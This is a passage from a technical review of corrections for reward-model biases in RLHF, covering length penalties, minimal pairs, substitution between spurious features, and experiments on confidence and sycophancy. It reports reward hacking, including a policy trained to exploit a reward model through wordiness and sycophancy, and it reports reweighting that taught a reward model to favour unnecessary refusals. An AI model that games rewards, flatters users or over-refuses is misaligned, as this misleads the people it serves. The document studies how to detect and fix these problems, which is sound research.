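The reward model also gives one score to the complete response instead of adding up a log-probability for every word, so lowering the score of a wrong answer does not require making the shared words less likely. If the two responses produce nearly the same internal state, the final layer receives only a small gradient. This may slow learning, but it does not teach the policy to avoid the correct answer.

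Separate reward models also tend to handle changes in wording better. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained separate reward models and DPO-style implicit ones on the same data, starting from the same six language models. The separate models were generally more accurate on paraphrased or translated responses. They attribute this to how each model computes the reward. A separate reward model learns mainly through internal states, which can be similar for different wordings of the same idea, while an implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens. Raising the implicit reward of one response can even lower that of a paraphrase. An implicit reward model trained on "lowers" against "raises" may therefore learn less about an answer that says salt "reduces" the freezing point. However, implicit models did as well or better when the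 test shifted to mathematics or code.

Switching from DPO to a separate reward model does not fix flaws in the pairs. Wrong labels, narrow edits and traces of the editor can distort the reward model's training just as they can distort training with DPO.

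## Optimising a policy against a corrected reward model

A separate reward model still has to train a policy or select its responses, and a correction that works on test pairs can fail at that stage, because the policy moves away from the tested responses towards whatever scores highest. In its standard form, RLHF maximises the average score minus β times the policy's divergence from its starting point. The best policy for this objective is

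π(response) ∝ π_start(response) × e^(score / β).

With β = 1, optimisation multiplies the ratio of two responses' probabilities by about 20 in favour of the one that scores 3 points higher. Responses too rare to appear in any test set can therefore become common if the reward model overrates them.

During RLHF, the reward model scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, so *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that the reward model's accuracy on other text may be misleading. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024), more accurate reward models tended to produce better policies, but reward models of similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. According to Lamparth and colleagues, the rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality in those experiments was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Malik and colleagues,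 who saw a similar gap with RewardBench 2, advise developers to reuse a high-scoring reward model's training recipe in their own setup rather than use the released model.

A fixed test can also miss an improvement. Lamparth and colleagues cite *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which trained a reward model on similar prompts with different correct answers. The training changed the reward model's accuracy on a preference test by at most one point, but people found the resulting policy more useful (57.8% against 50.9%).

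### Five outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues define the outcome of a correction by comparing two policies with the same starting point, one trained on the original reward and the other on the corrected reward. They ask whether true quality or the average of any other spurious feature differs between them.

| True quality | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
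|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

"Overcorrection" here covers both penalising a feature and removing one that carried useful information, such as length on questions that need detailed answers. The outcome can also depend on the data a developer used to estimate the correction.

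### Why fixed test data cannot separate them

Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on fixed test data can always distinguish success, success with a side effect, substitution and overcorrection, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response.

The proof uses three features, which can stand for length, confidence and accuracy. True quality depends only on accuracy, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. The correction removes length and leaves confidence plus accuracy. In the test data, the three features are unrelated.

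The features can still be correlated in the policy's own responses. If they follow a bell curve there, optimisation shifts the average of each feature by

(sum over all features of covariance with that feature × weight) / β.

Removing the weight on length therefore changes average confidence by minus the covariance of length and confidence, divided by β. The same goes for accuracy. With β = 1 and variances of 1, four starting policies give four different outcomes:

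| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.5 | −0.2 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

(The 0.2 is an example, and the proof allows any positive value below 0.5.) The test responses, their true quality and their scores before and after the correction are the same in all four cases, so every statistic computed from them is too, including accuracy, win rate and the correlation with length.

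Confidence falls in the substitution row because the definition counts a change in either direction. Confidence can rise when length is no longer rewarded only if longer responses are less confident. That is plausible, since models can hedge and write more when they are unsure.

The theorem shows that such cases exist but doesn't establish how common they are. It also assumes that the test responses come from a source other than the starting policy. If they come from that policy and β is known, a developer can weight each response by e^(score / β) to estimate the effect of optimisation. The estimate becomes unreliable when the optimised policy favours responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

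Rankings also don't capture the scale of the scores. Halving every score leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that narrows the spread of scores can therefore change the policy even if the reward model's accuracy on test pairs stays the same.

A matching theorem states that a developer who measures true quality and every spurious feature in the responses of both optimised policies can always identify the outcome. This follows almost directly from the definitions, and it also applies to DPO because it requires only the two policies. The theorem is hard to apply in practice because no one has a complete list of spurious features or a perfect measure of quality. Lamparth and colleagues accept that a real test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures.

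### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

Lamparth and colleagues then looked for substitution in actual training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward was the score from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B minus a length penalty:

reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100).

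The experiment used three values of λ, with four training runs for each. It measured confidence by asking the model questions from TriviaQA and having it state the probability that its answer was right.

| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
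| Multiple-choice accuracy (MMLU) | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned after an objection | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the model became less accurate and slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to which answers were right. A developer who tracked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have judged the correction a success. Sycophancy (last row) did not change significantly.

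The runs without a penalty kept the original accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the damage. Lamparth and colleagues class the result as harmful substitution, in which the policy gains reward through confidence instead of length. Their explanation draws on earlier evidence that reward models score hedged answers lower. In *One Bias After Another*, putting "I'm not entirely sure" before correct answers lowered the accuracy of five reward models by 22.6% on average. Hedges also add words, so under a length penalty a policy can gain reward in two ways by dropping them.

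The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the damage. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 0.24 to 0.43, but 0.15 of that increase came from lower accuracy and only 0.04 from higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward model favoured confident responses in these runs, or whether the penalised policies declined to answer more questions. The size of the accuracy loss is also uncertain, since the 95% interval for accuracy at λ = 8 is 0.29 to 0.52.

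The penalty was also not fitted to any measured bias. Training capped responses at 256 tokens, and without the penalty they grew by only 12 tokens on average. After training with λ = 8, the policy wrote shorter responses than the original model. The experiment therefore shows the effect of rewarding brevity, which is different from merely no longer rewarding length.

### Two published corrections under best-of-N

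Lamparth and colleagues also re-tested two published corrections for length bias. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the scores. The method in *One Bias After Another* compares the reward model's internal states on wordy and concise correct answers, then deletes the direction that separates them. For each prompt, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct wrote 64 responses, and each of five reward models picked one.

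After calibration, the average size of the correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval fell from 0.316 to 0.037 when the researchers pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-N only compares responses to the same prompt, and within prompts the average size of the correlation rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The win rates below compare the corrected reward model's picks with the original's, after adjusting for length.

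| Reward model | Correlation within prompts, original | After calibration | After deleting the direction | Win rate, calibration | Win rate, deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
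| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration gave three of the reward models a preference for shorter responses and strengthened AllenAI-Llama-8B's existing preference for them. On school mathematics, all five had a preference for longer responses after calibration, and accuracy with AllenAI-Llama-8B fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

Even the correlation within prompts predicts quality poorly. Deleting the direction brought this correlation close to zero for AllenAI-Llama-8B but produced the worst win rate in the table. After calibration, Skywork-Qwen-0.6B had the strongest preference for short responses, yet the responses it selected improved slightly.

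These results may understate how well calibration works. Three of the re-test's researchers, Fein, Kochenderfer and Lamparth, also helped develop the competing method, and they did not tune calibration for each reward model. The original calibration paper reported gains on RewardBench and in DPO. The re-test also did not measure other spurious features, so it cannot show whether the losses came from substitution or overcorrection.

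Minimal pairs avoid the pooling problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but the wider problem remains that a policy's responses may differ from the ones in the pairs.

### How length and sycophancy are linked

Correcting one feature is more likely to affect another if the two are linked in a policy's responses. Lamparth and colleagues measured the link between length and sycophancy in 14,375 responses by eight language models. The prompts were posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and other users had judged every poster to be at fault.

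Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were 124.5 characters shorter than the others (95% interval 108.9 to 140.0), after controlling for the model and the prompt. When the models gave a separate one-word verdict, siding with the poster was not reliably associated with the length of the full response. The result is observational, and a language model judged which responses were endorsements.

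A reward for brevity could therefore favour endorsement, perhaps because disagreement takes more explaining. But Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) found the opposite link in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. According to Lamparth and colleagues, a policy that learned to exploit a reward model through wordiness also became more sycophantic, and one that learned to exploit it through sycophancy also became wordier. So the effect of a length correction on sycophancy probably depends on the policy and the prompts.

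The link also matters when people edit responses for sycophancy. If the honest version is usually longer because it explains the disagreement, pairs that reward honesty will also reward length.

### How the survey classes data-based methods

Lamparth and colleagues examined 30 published corrections and found none with enough evidence to confirm success. In five, true quality fell in at least one setting. Twelve others improved the policy but did not track enough other features, and the remaining thirteen had no usable comparison of policies. The table shows the methods most relevant to training data.

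| Method | Policy quality | Features tracked in the policy | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Improved | Length | Not confirmed |
| Crome | Improved | Length, refusals | Not confirmed |
| Kim and colleagues' edited pairs | Improved | Length | Not confirmed |
| Singhal and colleagues' length balancing | Fell on RLCD, rose on Stack | Length | Overcorrection or harmful substitution on RLCD |
| Wang, Donoway and Murfet's reweighting | No policy trained | None | Undetermined |

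A method marked "not confirmed" may still have worked. Crome's gains in best-of-N and DPO are evidence of better policies, but confidence or some other feature that no one measured could also have risen. Refusals of harmless prompts were 0.1 to 0.7 points more common with Crome than with ordinary training, a small difference for which the paper reports no uncertainty. The survey does not include Bharadwaj and colleagues' opposed pairs, Moya and colleagues' tie training or DynaCF.

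Changing the data can also harm a policy. When Bu and colleagues repeated length balancing on WebGPT, the resulting policy won 25% of comparisons and lost 45%. Its answers averaged 125 tokens, down from 198 before reinforcement learning.

Wang and colleagues' reweighting may have replaced one bias in a reward model with another. It reduced the model's preference for length, but accuracy fell by 44 points on one group of easy comparisons, where the right response to a harmless prompt is to comply. They traced the fall to pairs in which a long, helpful response had beaten a short refusal. Giving these pairs less weight taught the model to favour unnecessary refusals.

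Beigi and colleagues tested a data-based correction that uses a policy's own failures. They trained one policy to exploit a reward model, retrained the reward model on the exploitative responses and then trained a new policy. With Llama-3.1-8B, this gave the following results:

| Measure | Original reward model | Retrained reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 67.6% | 43.1% |
| Helpfulness score | 79.2 | 70.4 |
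| Win rate against the policy before RLHF | 62.3% | 64.8% |

The win rate rose while helpfulness fell, so whether this counts as a success depends on how true quality is measured. Two other models showed the same pattern. In a separate experiment on length, the average response shrank from 341 to 184 tokens, and the win rate rose from 56.2% to 61.3%. The pairs in that experiment were not minimal, and the main results do not show whether correcting sycophancy changed length or the reverse.

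### What carries over to minimal pairs

The GRPO experiment used a penalty on the score, not minimal-pair data, so it is only indirect evidence about minimal pairs. The theorem carries over more easily because, for a separate reward model, its proof doesn't depend on how the corrected reward was produced. Lamparth and colleagues, however, prove it only for corrections that act directly on a reward, and merely expect it to extend to changes in training data. If minimal pairs removed length from the sum and left confidence and accuracy, the same four starting policies would produce the same four outcomes. The argument is less direct if a developer builds the pairs from the starting policy's responses, because the corrected reward then varies with that policy.

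How far the experimental result carries over depends on the kind of pair. Opposed pairs can give length a negative weight, so the reward model acts as if it had a length penalty. Some existing reward models may already penalise length this way. In *One Bias After Another*, several recent models whose developers had curated the data against length bias were less likely to choose a correct solution when it was lengthened from about 171 to 477 words. Kim and colleagues' corrected rewards, which roughly halved answer length, may have had a similar effect.

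Accurate tie pairs shrink the weight on length towards zero without making it negative, so they don't lead a policy to cut hedges just to save words. The policy may still drop hedges because the reward model penalises them, as it could have done before the correction. Quality pairs barely change the weight on length, so their main risk is that the original bias remains.

Ties that vary only one feature can still cause substitution, as in the earlier example with length and bold text. The table applies the formula from the proof to the weights in that example, with β = 1 and variances of 1. The length penalty in the second row and the ties in the third row reduce the weight on length by the same amount.

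| Correction | Weight on length | Weight on bold text | Rise in bold text if correlated with length at 0.5 | Rise in bold text if unrelated to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Length penalty | 0.086 | 0.100 | 0.143 | 0.100 |
| Ties that vary only length | 0.086 | 0.157 | 0.200 | 0.157 |
| Ties that vary both, independently | 0.107 | 0.073 | 0.127 | 0.073 |

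Ties that vary only length leave the amount of bold text unchanged if length and bold text are as closely linked in the policy's responses as in the training pairs. If the two are unrelated in the policy's responses, bold text increases by more than half, whereas a length penalty would not have increased it. Ties that vary both features reduce bold text in either case. An evaluation would reveal the extra weight on bold text if it included a controlled test of that feature.

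Ties are harder to use for confidence, because a hedge is useful when the answer is doubtful. *One Bias After Another* proposes that a reward model should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and finally a direct wrong one. Pairs built on this ranking would target the preference for confidence without training the model to ignore hedging.

### An experiment that would test minimal pairs

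A proper test would train several reward models on the same set of ordinary preferences. One would get no additional data, and each of the others would get the same number of additional pairs of a single type, either quality, tie, opposed or ordinary. The language model that edits the minimal pairs would also label the additional ordinary pairs, as in the cleaner control for Crome. A length penalty on the uncorrected reward model would link the results to the GRPO experiment.

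Each reward model would then guide at least two starting policies from different model families, as Lamparth and colleagues recommend, through both best-of-N and reinforcement learning. Because retraining can change the spread of the scores, the researchers would report that spread and compare policies that had moved equally far from their starting points. They would track these measures in every policy:

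| Property | Measure |
|---|---|
| Length and formatting | Tokens, lists, headings and bold text in answers to ordinary prompts |
| Confidence | Stated probabilities on trivia questions, and hedges in ordinary answers |
| Sycophancy | Correct answers abandoned after an objection, and false claims endorsed |
| Refusals | Separate rates for harmless and harmful prompts |
| Traces of the editor | How often a classifier mistakes the policy's responses for edited text |
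| Accuracy | Open-ended factual questions, mathematics and multiple choice |
| Overall quality | Human comparisons of responses of similar length |

Open-ended questions are essential for evaluation because multiple-choice accuracy did not reveal the damage in the GRPO experiment. The interval for accuracy in that experiment was also wide, which suggests running more than four seeds.

Varying the share of minimal pairs would help explain any loss of quality. If a small share improves the policy and a large share harms it, the correction was too strong. If every share harms it and the other features stay the same, the pairs probably removed something useful. After training, editors would build new minimal pairs from the optimised policies' responses and check whether the reward models still ignore the spurious features in them. The strongest result for minimal pairs would be higher open-ended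 accuracy than with the extra ordinary pairs, without an unwanted change in any other feature.
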